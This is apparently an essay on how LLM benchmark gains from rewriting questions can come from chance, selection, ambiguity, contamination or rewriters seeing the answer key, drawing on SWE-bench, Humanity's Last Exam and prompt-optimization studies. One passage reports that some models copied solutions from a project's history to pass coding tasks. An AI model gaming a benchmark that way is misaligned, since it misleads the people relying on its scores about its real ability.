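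Mitra and Mahmud also ran an unchanged prompt twice with GPT-4o-mini on 42 IFBench questions, and only one result flipped. In the main experiment, with the same solver and benchmark, ten flipped with the revised prompt. The two experiments started from different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the new wording caused most of the ten flips. Six went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a split that chance often produces (p = 0.75), so the new wording may have changed results without making the solver noticeably better.

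### The best of six attempts

Chance has a much larger effect when a researcher tries several versions of each question and counts the question as solved if any of them succeeded. This is oracle selection, so called because someone has to know the right answer to pick the successful version. Suppose a solver has a 40 percent chance of getting each question right on each attempt, and rewriting has no effect at all. The chance that six independent attempts all fail is 0.6⁶, so the best of six succeeds with probability

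1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.95

Accuracy appears to rise 55 points, from 40 to 95 percent, even though the rewrites had no effect. The comparison is unfair because the model got one attempt with the original wording and six with the rewrites.

Real solvers usually gain less than this from extra attempts, because many of their errors repeat. A solver that misunderstands a chemical reaction will probably misunderstand it on all six attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula, in which each question i has its own chance of success pᵢ:

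best-of-k accuracy = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The result depends on how the chances are spread over the questions. These three imaginary solvers all average 40 percent on a single attempt:

| Chance of success on 100 questions | One attempt | Best of six |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent on every question | 40% | 95% |
| Certain on 20, even odds on 40, none on 40 | 40% | 59% |
| Certain on 40, none on 60 | 40% | 40% |

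Extra attempts help only on questions the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so they add nothing in the last row, where the solver's result on each question never changes.

Measurements on current models fall between these extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing tasks, ran each model eight times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 percent of the tasks on a single attempt and 85 percent on the best of six. If its attempts were independent, the best-of-six figure would have been 99.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 40 percent on one attempt, the same rate as in the example. It passed all six attempts on 11 percent of the tasks, compared with the 0.4 percent expected if attempts were independent. Errors repeated even more in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents. In eight runs of the baseline agent on 128 tasks,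 83 tasks were never solved and 10 were solved every time, so chance could affect the result on only 35.

Still, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 16 points from selection without any change in wording. A study that reports the best of several rewrites therefore needs a comparison with the same number of attempts at the original question, and Zhang and colleagues included one in *Same Task, Different Statement*. Those attempts need some randomness, because at temperature zero a solver gives nearly the same answer each time, while six wordings can still produce six different answers. Repeating the original question would then understate the effect of luck.

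### Choosing one prompt for all questions

Selection also inflates gains when a researcher chooses a single prompt for the whole benchmark. If four prompts each have a true accuracy of 50 percent, each one's score on a 16-question test has a standard error of 12.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the four scores will on average be about 13 points too high. Using the same 16 questions for all four prompts usually reduces this inflation because the scores tend to rise and fall together, but some of the top-scoring prompt's lead is still luck.

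*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When the programs used 16 questions for selection, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

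They found the same problem in the scores that GEPA, a widely used optimizer, relies on to choose a prompt. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into types, the improvement measured on 16 selection questions was 38.8 points, while the real improvement was 19.2. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, one prompt's selection score was 6.2 points higher, but the prompt was really 0.9 points worse. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so these figures don't discredit them.

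*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the best score on reused questions overstates performance more as researchers try more prompts. Testing on fresh questions removes this bias, though a small set gives only a rough estimate. When Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions of the 16-question loops on 64 fresh questions, the average bias disappeared, but the typical error of a single estimate was still about 6 points.

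### The task where every method helped

When a search compares many candidate prompts on only a few questions, it can easily choose one that is worse than the original. *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimization methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each combination three times. Each run tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions, then scored the chosen prompt on 100 new questions. In 49 percent of the 72 runs, the chosen prompt scored below the unoptimized one.

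However, the overall figure combines very different results across tasks. On HelpSteer2, where a model evaluates responses, all six methods beat the unoptimized prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. On each of the other three tasks, the average change across methods was slightly negative. If nearly all the HelpSteer2 runs improved the score, roughly two thirds of the runs on the other tasks lowered it.

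HelpSteer2 was the only one of the four tasks that required a particular output format. The model had to assess responses against a structured rubric and give the result in JSON. Haiku could do this when prompted, but by default it wrote ordinary prose, which the other three tasks accepted. Every method that scored about 74 or higher on HelpSteer2 arrived at a prompt with this same rubric and JSON structure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this pattern "can but doesn't" and attribute the gain to a latent capability.

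In one sense they are right. No training took place, so the ability to follow a rubric and write JSON must already have been in the weights. But the result doesn't show that Haiku had a hidden ability to judge responses better, because the new format may have earned more credit for judgments of the same quality. Scoring the judgments separately from their format, or testing a prompt that asks for JSON without a rubric, would help show whether the rubric improved the judgments.

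Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest testing 10 to 20 prompts on 20 questions before optimizing, and going ahead if the best one beats the original by more than 2 points. This quick check correctly separated their one successful task from the other three, but it is subject to the same selection effect. If each answer is simply right or wrong, one lucky answer in 20 adds 5 points, so the best of 10 equally good prompts would often pass.

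The gain on HelpSteer2 also depended on the model. With Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods beat the unoptimized prompt on that benchmark. On Feedback-Bench, four of the six beat it with Nova Lite, but only one did with Haiku. One model may leave out a format by default that another already uses or can't benefit from, so even a real gain from a better prompt may disappear when the model changes.

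## What does a gain show when the original question was ambiguous?

Even with fair scoring and enough runs to rule out luck, a rewrite can raise a score just by settling what the question meant. Suppose a solver reads an ambiguous question the way its author intended 60 percent of the time. When it does, it answers correctly 90 percent of the time, and the answer key rejects whatever it answers under any other reading. Its accuracy is

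0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

A rewrite that leaves only the intended reading raises accuracy from 54 to 90 percent, but the solver is no better at working out answers than before.

Researchers can check for this without rewriting anything, by marking each answer according to the reading the solver adopted. For the pen question, this means accepting 3 from a solver that took 28 as a minimum. In the other 40 percent of cases, the solver was answering a different question and may have answered it well. If it is equally good under both readings, the new score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same as after the rewrite, which means the rewrite repaired the test. If the new score is still well below 90 percent, the rewrite must have done something else too.

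For the score to rise, the rewriter also has to choose the intended reading more often than the solver does. If the rewriter guesses that reading correctly 60 percent of the time and rewrites the question to match its guess, the score stays at 54 percent. If it guesses correctly 80 percent of the time, the score rises to 72 percent.

The original 54 percent was unfair if the question was poorly worded, as it would be if careful people also split 60 to 40 over its meaning. But if nearly all of them read it the same way, a solver that reads it differently has misunderstood it. Someone who asks an assistant to book a table for Friday shouldn't have to add that they mean the coming Friday. Choosing the likely reading takes knowledge of language and of what people usually want, and some tests are meant to measure that knowledge. On such a test, 54 percent is a fair score for interpretation and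 problem-solving together, and if the questions were clarified, the test would no longer measure interpretation.

### The "even month" example

Rephrase and Respond, the 2023 method in which a model rewords a question before answering it, began with questions that GPT-4 had misread. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had tested GPT-4 on whether famous people were born on an even day, in an even month or in an even year. When asked about Mother Teresa, who was born in August, GPT-4 might call August an odd month. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that the model needed to reason in writing before it could use a fact it knew. But Deng and colleagues, who developed Rephrase and Respond, looked at GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, and August has 31.

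When instructed to rephrase and expand the question before answering, GPT-4 improved from 58 to 84 percent accuracy on the even-month questions and from 65 to 90 percent on average over ten tasks. Four other wordings of the instruction gave averages between 87 and 89 percent. No person supplied the intended meaning, so if the rewrites did fix a misreading, GPT-4 must already have been able to find the right reading, which would be a latent capability, though one for interpreting questions.

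It is less clear how much of the gain came from fixing misreadings. A wrong reading can still lead to the right answer, so the earlier formula needs another term:

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × m

Here r is the chance of choosing the intended reading, a is accuracy under that reading, and m is the chance that another reading happens to give the answer in the key. For yes-or-no questions, m can be large. A solver that always counted the days in the month would be right for seven of the twelve months, or 58 percent of the time if birthdays are spread evenly. GPT-4's original score was almost exactly that, but with only 105 questions, random guessing could also have produced it.

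Results on the other tasks suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. "Even day" and "even year" are harder to misread than "even month", yet accuracy on them rose more, from 54 to 93 percent and from 57 to 90. The largest gain, from 21 to 87 percent, was in joining the last letters of four names, a task where it's hard to think of a second reading. Deng and colleagues take a larger gain as a sign that the question was less well designed. But their instruction also led GPT-4 to write more before answering, and if Allen-Zhu and Li were right, that alone would have helped.

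Deng and colleagues also gave GPT-4's rewrites to Vicuna, a much weaker model. Vicuna got 61 percent of the even-month questions right with GPT-4's rewrites and 56 percent with its own, a difference of five questions. If misreading had been Vicuna's main problem, a clear question should have helped it far more.

Later results for the method are mixed. In April 2026, Zhou and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own trained rewriter and compared both with plain chain-of-thought prompting. The small model Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.37 percent on six benchmarks with Rephrase and Respond and 45.43 percent with chain of thought. But compared with chain of thought, Rephrase and Respond raised accuracy from 64.2 to 72.8 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered it from 74.6 to 65.6 percent on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school word problems. Among six other models tested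 on MATH-500, the two largest gained 4 to 5 points and the other four lost 0.6 to 2.6 points.

In these comparisons, the solver could reason in writing whether or not the question was rewritten, so any benefit that came just from writing more would mostly disappear. Most math problems also have only one sensible reading, so a rewrite has little to clarify and can still drop or garble a detail.

### Software tasks with unstated requirements

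A short request to change a program can leave dozens of details open. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests from the project's own fix determine whether it succeeded. The developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and the person who reported the problem usually didn't know what the tests would contain.

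OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a severe example of this mismatch. A user noticed that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored an option called "copy", and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the hidden test, the new code must warn that the option is deprecated, using the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion. A good programmer might guess that a warning was needed, but not its wording.

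OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI treated a flaw as severe if any of them did. The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks as underspecified and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. After removing 68.3 percent of the tasks for these and other problems, OpenAI selected 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 16 percent of the original benchmark and 33.2 percent of the new one. Scores also rose within groups of tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from selecting easier tasks.

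No one reworded these tasks, so the two scores come from different sets of questions, and we can't count how many answers changed. We can still roughly estimate how much the flagged tasks lowered the score. If GPT-4o would solve 33.2 percent of all the unflagged tasks, those account for about 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points would then come from the flagged tasks, so it would have solved about 8 percent of them. GPT-4o could not solve most of the flagged tasks, but some were solvable, which is to be expected because a single reviewer's objection is enough to remove a task.

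The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify, such as a function named "get_annotation". In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention. One description, for example, covered a single bug in a mathematical routine, but the tests covered three.

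Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly call for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. This is contamination, the presence of benchmark material in the training data. Judging by the score alone, the solver would seem to have become good at inferring what people want. Remembering the real fix raises r in the formula, so a solver can do better on ambiguous tasks without getting better at interpretation or programming.

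In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) added the missing information. People wrote a list of requirements for each task, based on the tests and the original fix, and where necessary named the functions that the tests would use. One request was for a book catalog to use Google Books as an extra data source. The requirements add that if Google Books returns more than one match, the program must log a warning and skip the entry.

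They then removed these additions and tested two models on the problem statements alone. GPT-5 fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. Deng, Da and colleagues attribute the drop to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions and so reject valid alternatives. If that fully explains the drop, the models could still write valid solutions from the problem statements alone, but about two thirds of the solutions that would have passed with the additions failed because some detail differed from what the tests required.

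However, besides supplying names, the added requirements may make the work easier, because they settle design decisions the programmer would otherwise have to make, such as what to do about two matching books. Engineers could separate the two effects by judging the rejected solutions against the original request, as in re-marking the pen question under both readings. Deng, Da and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores, which include the additions, measure how well a model carries out a detailed request rather than how well it resolves ambiguity.

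OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two. In eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent. Since only about 70 percent of the tasks are estimated to be sound, the top model must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. The research firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June, after finding that some models had copied the solution from a project's history.

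OpenAI no longer endorses either benchmark, but companies have regularly reported scores on both when launching models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still reported their results, with footnotes about memorization. OpenAI also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks.

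OpenAI's auditors distinguished reasonable ambiguity, which a programmer can resolve by studying the nearby code and the project's conventions, from missing requirements that nobody could infer. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* deliberately includes the first kind. For example, it cuts the Google Books request from 6,008 characters in SWE-Bench Pro to 639, with no function names. To avoid rejecting valid alternatives, an AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution. The top model on the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 24 percent of the tasks. Success also depends on code quality, so that figure doesn't show how often the model misjudged what the user wanted.

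Coding tools do seem to have this problem in everyday use. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, was partly a response to models that struggle to infer users' intent and respect unstated constraints. A score on fully specified tasks overstates how well these tools work for customers who send one-line requests.

### Asking instead of guessing

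When the request and its context don't settle the meaning, the best response may be a question. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet all its stated requirements but aren't what the person wanted. They distinguish this from the model's own uncertainty. A model can give many different answers to a hard question that has only one meaning. It can also answer consistently when it has misunderstood the question, for example by always reading "even month" as a month with an even number of days.

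Training a model on people's typical preferences makes it better at guessing, but it will still guess wrong for a user who wants something unusual. A question works for that user too, at the cost of some of their time, so it should rule out as much as possible. If all the remaining solutions are equally likely, the expected information from a question q, in bits, is

EIG(q) = log₂|H| − Σₐ (|Hₐ| / |H|) log₂|Hₐ|

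where |H| is the number of solutions that fit the request and |Hₐ| is the number that would still fit after answer a. With eight possible solutions, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four is worth 1 bit. One that splits them seven and one is worth about 0.54 bits. For the pen question, "Does Dana want exactly 28?" separates the two readings, while "What color should the pens be?" is worth nothing.

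Kobalczyk and colleagues suspected that models are better at producing solutions than at judging which question would be useful. So they had the model write several candidate solutions and several candidate questions, then chose the question that divided the solutions most evenly. In a game of twenty questions and in code generation, this worked better than having the model reason only about which question to ask. But if the candidate solutions all share the same misreading, no question about it will divide them, so none will seem worth asking.

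Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, had models identify the type of ambiguity in a web search before writing a clarifying question. A search term may have several meanings, or the whole query may be too broad or too narrow. Someone who searches for "mirror effect in small room" might want an explanation of how mirrors change the look of a space, or just decorating tips. Tang and colleagues judged the questions by their similarity to questions people had written and by whether a simulated user's replies improved the search results. The second measure is more relevant here, since a question can resemble a human one and still fail to address what confused the solver.

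A solver that detects an ambiguity can score the same as one that only benefits when someone else removes it. To tell them apart, researchers have to let the solver ask for clarification and test it on both clear and ambiguous questions. Here are three imaginary solvers with the same 60 and 90 percent figures as before. Each gets a truthful reply if it asks what an ambiguous question means.

| Solver | Ambiguous question, must answer | Clarified question | Ambiguous question, may ask | Asks about clear questions |
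|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 54% | 90% | 54% | Never |
| Asks when there are two readings | 54% | 90% | 90% | Never |
| Asks about everything | 54% | 90% | 90% | Always |

An ordinary rewriting experiment would measure the first two columns of scores, which are identical for all three solvers. The third column identifies the solver that never asks, and only the clear questions identify the one that asks about everything. Real solvers will fall in between. One that asks about half the ambiguous questions, regardless of whether it would have misread them, scores 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 72 percent.

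A solver can show that it has noticed an ambiguity by answering each reading instead of asking which one is meant. For example, it could reply that Dana needs three packs if spare pens are fine and four if she wants exactly 28. A person would probably find that more useful than either number alone, but a scoring program that accepts only "4" would mark it wrong.

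## Did the rewriter pass on information about the answer?

A rewriter that resolves an ambiguity has to pick a reading, and it can most reliably pick the one the benchmark accepts by looking at the answer key. In the earlier example, a rewriter that guessed the intended reading 80 percent of the time gained 18 points. A rewriter with the key could pick correctly every time and gain 36 points. Half of that gain would come from having seen the answers, even if no rewrite mentioned them.

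This problem affects one of the largest published gains from rewriting. Majurski and Matuszek raised gpt-5-mini's accuracy on part of Humanity's Last Exam from 13.9 to 37.2 percent and attribute the improvement to clearer questions. The solver saw only the rewritten question, but the rewriter's prompt included a field for the correct answer.

### From question to rewrite

Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering and add what they find to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search often returns a passage that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. Majurski and Matuszek wanted to know whether such a passage, which they call answer-free context, could still help by clarifying what the question was about.

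The questions came from 15 sets. Ten were public question-answering benchmarks released between 2016 and 2022, one was the exam subset, and language models had generated the other four from two documents published in 2025. Each question came with a passage containing the answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b received the question, the answer and the passage, and cut whatever gave the answer away while changing as little else as possible.

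The rewriter then received the question, the correct answer and a passage. Its instructions were to fill in background and state assumptions without changing the correct answer or giving it away. Three models each rewrote every question separately. The rewriter also had to answer the question it had written. Majurski and Matuszek used that answer only to check that the question was still on the same topic, and always scored solvers against the benchmark's original answer key.

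Next, gpt-oss-120b rated how similar the new question and answer were to the originals and, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much each version of the question gave away its answer. Majurski and Matuszek discarded rewrites that differed too much from the originals or gave away more of the answer than the original question did.

Finally, 19 solvers, from a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to GPT-5, answered the questions in three conditions: the original question alone, the original question after the answer-free passage, and the rewritten question alone. Majurski and Matuszek also tried the rewritten question with the passage. They report three average differences. If all three cover the same solvers and benchmarks, we can use them to work out how each condition compares with the original question alone.

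| What the solver saw | Average accuracy compared with the original question |
|---|---|
| Original question and answer-free passage | −0.4 points |
| Rewritten question | +13.0 points |
| Rewritten question and answer-free passage | +8.3 points |

The passage did not improve the average solver's accuracy when added to the original question, and it lowered accuracy by almost 5 points when added to the rewritten one. This is odd if the passage supplied the information that made the rewrites clearer. Perhaps solvers can't use such a passage until a rewriter has worked it into the question, which is roughly what Majurski and Matuszek believe. A passage with its key fact removed may also distract solvers, who might pick out some other fact from it. Or the useful information in the rewrites may have come from somewhere other than the passage.

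### What the rewriter knew

Majurski and Matuszek acknowledge that a rewritten question usually contains details from the passage, so comparing it with the original question alone is unfair. They therefore use a stricter test, comparing it with the original question plus the passage, and describe these two conditions as "on even footing information-wise". Rewritten questions scored 13.5 points higher on average in that comparison.

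But they report giving the rewriter the correct answer to every question, and the prompt they print includes it. They describe no version without it. The solver in the comparison condition had only the question and the passage, while the rewriter also had the answer. Their released code could show whether the answer field was left empty in the answer-free runs, but nothing in the paper suggests that it was.

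Majurski and Matuszek checked for one kind of leak. They found that solvers didn't improve when given the answer-free passage, and concluded that the passage no longer contained the answer and that any later gain must come from disambiguation. The check supports the first conclusion, but it can't rule out that information reached the rewritten question directly from the answer field.

Their own example suggests how this could happen. The original question is "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?" The answer-free passage lists uses of several zinc compounds, but its only information about lasers is that zinc sulfide crystals are used in them. The rewritten question asks which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum these lasers generally operate in.

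"What kind of laser" could be answered with "solid-state", "pulsed", "surgical" or "infrared". The rewritten question specifies a region of the spectrum, so the answer in the key is presumably one, such as the mid-infrared. Nothing in the passage suggests that interpretation. The rewriter may have known enough about zinc sulfide to guess it, but with the answer in its prompt, it would not have needed to guess.

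Knowing the type of answer can greatly improve a solver's chance of being right. A solver that knows nothing about zinc sulfide might consider four readings of the question equally likely, each with three equally plausible answers. It would have a 1 in 12 chance of giving the answer in the key. If the rewritten question specifies the spectrum, the chance rises to 1 in 3. By Pass's measure, the rewrite is worth 2 bits, although it never mentions the infrared.

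The rewrite is clearer than the original, but if the rewriter learned from the answer key which reading to choose, the rewrite also leaked information about the answer. Someone who wants to know about zinc sulfide lasers can't give a rewriter the key, so they might not be able to get the same clarification. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues' conditions for a meaning-preserving rewrite exclude this setup by requiring the rewriter to work from the question alone.

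*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) also found that clarifying vague questions raises scores. It used a language model to find underspecified questions in popular benchmarks, then tested fully specified versions, and accuracy consistently improved. The question in the title, for example, doesn't specify the championship, the measure of wealth or the year. However, the study held the correct answer fixed, so each rewrite had to add details that made that answer right. The original question doesn't contain those details, so here too the gain depends partly on how the rewriter found them.

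A rewriter can also leak the answer to an estimation problem through the assumptions it adds. Majurski and Matuszek single out a benchmark of Fermi problems, which ask for rough calculations such as how much coffee people drank at a conference, as one where rewriting helped significantly. A rewriter told to state its assumptions might specify 2,000 people drinking two cups a day for three days. These assumptions make the question clearer, but they also reduce it to multiplication. If the rewriter has access to the reference answer of 12,000 cups, it can choose assumptions that produce exactly that number.

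### What the filters could catch

Majurski and Matuszek's prompt repeatedly forbids the rewriter to include the answer or anything that would give it away, and they intended the judge's ratings to catch failures. They argue that removing the rewrites with higher giveaway scores leaves a benchmark that is "strictly more difficult" than the original, but solvers scored 13 points higher on it than on the original.

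The judge's instructions target leaks more blatant than a hint about the type of answer. They set a rating of 10 for a question that contains the information needed to answer it and 1 for a question that contains none. The zinc sulfide rewrite doesn't name a part of the spectrum, so a judge could reasonably give it the same low rating as the original question, and a rewrite passed if the two ratings were equal. The judge was also one of the three rewriters, so it rated some of its own rewrites.

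The prompt gave the rewriter competing instructions. It called for a question "as short as is reasonable", but also for one that was as long as necessary and included all relevant information from the passage. Each extra fact could be harmless background or a step toward the answer, and the rewriter had to judge which it was with access to the answer.

The filters and instructions probably prevented the most obvious leaks. Even with the rewritten questions, gpt-5-mini got 63 percent of the exam subset wrong, which would be hard to explain if those questions stated the answers. Across all the benchmarks, rewriting also helped much less than giving solvers a passage that contained the answer. So if leakage contributed to the gain, it probably came through partial hints like the one about the spectrum. A perplexity test, which measures how much more predictable the rewrite makes the correct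 answer, could detect some of these hints.

### The exam result

The exam subset contains 149 chemistry and biology questions that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, validated against published research. Each question is worth about 0.7 points, and gpt-5-mini got about 35 more right after rewriting, or slightly fewer if the filters removed some questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a net change of that size would give a p-value below 0.01 in McNemar's test even if rewriting had changed every answer from wrong to right or right to wrong. The headline result comes from one of 57 possible pairings of solver and rewriter, so its size may be somewhat inflated.

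A gain of this size needn't mean the solver had a hidden ability. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, found gains of 30 to 40 points on items where the question or the answer key had been wrong. FutureHouse's validation should have removed many such errors from the subset, but a question can have a well-supported answer and still be somewhat ambiguous.

More importantly, on the exam subset and the four generated tests, the rewritten question had no consistent advantage over the original question with the answer-free passage, and the typical solver did about as well with either. The jump from 13.9 to 37.2 percent is relative to the original question alone, a comparison Majurski and Matuszek themselves consider unfair. The gain on these tests may therefore have come largely from extra facts, which would help whether they were in a passage or in a longer question.

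Majurski and Matuszek suggest that harder questions benefit more from the full text than from a condensed version. But the five benchmarks that showed no consistent advantage were also the only ones released after all the solvers' training data had been collected. As they point out, rewriting may help less either because a question demands reasoning or because the solver can't have seen it in training. If the second explanation is right, the gains on older benchmarks partly reflect contamination.

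Leakage would produce the same pattern. A hint about the type of answer helps a lot when the answer is a single remembered fact, such as a region of the spectrum, but much less when the solver has to work through a chain of chemical reactions. Differences in clarity could also produce the pattern, since many of the older questions are short and vague, while experts reviewed the exam's questions. To separate these explanations, researchers would need new questions that require only recall and old ones that require reasoning.

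The scores from this experiment look low by current standards. The best model scored 8 percent when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2 percent with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures aren't directly comparable with gpt-5-mini's 37.2 percent. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, many rankings exclude tools, and some mix scores for all 2,500 questions with the typically higher scores for text-only questions. Search engines have also indexed copies of the exam, so a model that can search the web may find the answers.

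Still, a model that scores 74 percent must be able to interpret most of the questions as written. The original wording is therefore less likely to have been the main obstacle on this exam, although a weaker solver like gpt-5-mini may need clarifications that a stronger one doesn't.

### Does separating the two jobs help?

Majurski and Matuszek believe that rewriting works because it separates interpreting a question from answering it. Their main evidence is an experiment in which the solver did both in a single step. It received the original question, the answer-free passage and a lightly modified version of the rewriting prompt, and had to clarify the question before answering it. The gain disappeared, both for models that produce a separate block of reasoning and for those that don't. They conclude that the two tasks compete for the model's attention.

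However, combining the tasks also changed whether the rewriter had the correct answer. The separate rewriter had it, but the solver rewriting for itself must have lacked it. The paper doesn't mention removing the answer from the prompt for this experiment, but a solver given the answer could have copied it and scored close to 100 percent. If the original gain depended on hints from the answer, it would disappear here regardless of how the tasks were divided.

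Many of the solvers also lost a better rewriter when they had to reword the questions themselves. In the main experiment, a model with a billion weights received questions reworded by models at least 20 times its size, and it may have done a worse job on its own. The three rewriters were also among the 19 solvers, so researchers could remove this difference by comparing each one's results on its own rewrites. They would also have to hide the answer and have the model rewrite in one call and answer in another. If a gain returned, separating the two tasks would be the likely reason.

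With Rephrase and Respond, GPT-4 improved when it rewrote and answered the question in a single response, with no access to the answers. This counts against Majurski and Matuszek's claim that distinct phases are necessary, but doesn't refute it, because the tasks were much simpler and later results were mixed.

Their other evidence comes from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are. Majurski and Matuszek found that in 222 of 243 cases (91 percent), the rewritten questions were closer to the passage than the originals by this measure, and accuracy also rose. They suggest that rewriting puts the solver in the right "frame of mind".

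That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If similarity rose in 96 percent of cases and accuracy rose independently in 95 percent, both would rise in about 91 percent. Similarity was almost bound to rise, since the prompt told the rewriter to put information from the passage into the question. It also rose in the cases on the newer benchmarks where accuracy fell. A rewrite that passed on hints from the answer would probably move closer to the passage too, so we can't use similarity to determine whether a rewrite leaked the answer or clarified the question.

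### Looking for leaks afterward

One way to detect a leak is to remove the suspicious words and test the solver again. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this with rewritten passages in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*. In their systems, one model condensed the retrieved documents and a second used the result to answer the question. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

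In one test on questions that require facts from several documents, condensing the text raised the score from 17.5 to 62.2. Li and colleagues then replaced the correct answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared in the condensed text, and the score dropped to 21.6. As a control for the effect of editing the text at all, they instead replaced a random phrase of the same length, which lowered the score only to 60.2. Across twelve runs with three families of solvers, replacing the answer lowered the score by 28 to 64 points more than replacing a random phrase.

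The choice of placeholder affected the result. With the usual one, the score stayed 4.1 points above that of the raw documents, which might suggest that condensing had some benefit apart from the answer. With four other placeholders, the score was 3.3 to 7.8 points below that of the raw documents. Li and colleagues therefore rely on the comparison with the random edit, in which both versions contain the same placeholder.

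The rewriters received the question and the documents but not the answer key, and a summary written to help someone answer a question should contain the answer if the documents do. These results therefore don't show that the rewriters cheated. In the experiment, the gain depended heavily on the answer being in the text, so better organization can't explain most of it.

The same test would miss the hint in the zinc sulfide question, because there is no answer to delete. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method also misses paraphrased answers. A version suited to questions could change only "which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum" back to "what kind" and compare how much of the gain is lost with the loss from an equally small edit elsewhere. If most of the gain vanished, then naming the type of answer had produced most of it, but it would still be unclear whether the rewriter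 got that type from the answer key.

A statistical test can check for leaked hints without anyone reading the rewrites. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, tests five models on public questions and two new versions of each. If a new version contains a hint, several models should benefit from it on the same question. The audit counts the questions that at least two models get wrong in the public form and right in both new forms, then compares that count with the count after each model's results are shuffled among the questions. On a set of grade-school math problems, the count was below the level expected by chance, so the test found no sign of leaked hints.

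Majurski and Matuszek have 19 solvers and three rewrites per question, which is more than enough data to check whether improvements cluster on particular questions. Clustering would show that the rewrites of those questions had given many solvers something useful. But removing a real ambiguity would also help many solvers at once, so even a clear result would not show whether the rewriter had passed on information about the answer.

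### Two missing controls

The most direct way to test whether the answer mattered is to change what the rewriter is given. In the first control, the rewriter gets the same question, passage and instructions, but not the answer. Any remaining gain can't have come from the answer field. For example, if gpt-5-mini reached 30 percent on the exam subset with these rewrites, about 16 of the 23 points gained would not have required the answer.

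The filters would need to change as well. The judge compares the rewriter's answer with the original answer, so it tends to discard rewrites that chose the wrong reading. Keeping that filter would make a rewriter that guessed badly look better than it was. Researchers could instead keep every rewrite, or replace each rejected rewrite with the original question and include that question's score in the total. The passages are a subtler problem, because people originally paired them with the questions as sources for the answers, and a model that knew the answers then edited them. Passages from an ordinary search would better show what a user could expect.

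The second control gives the rewriter a plausible false answer. For the zinc sulfide question, this could be "ultraviolet", which is the same type of answer as the presumed correct one, or "solid-state", which is a different type. The solver still sees only the rewritten question, and researchers score its response against the true answer key. The table lists the expected result in each case.

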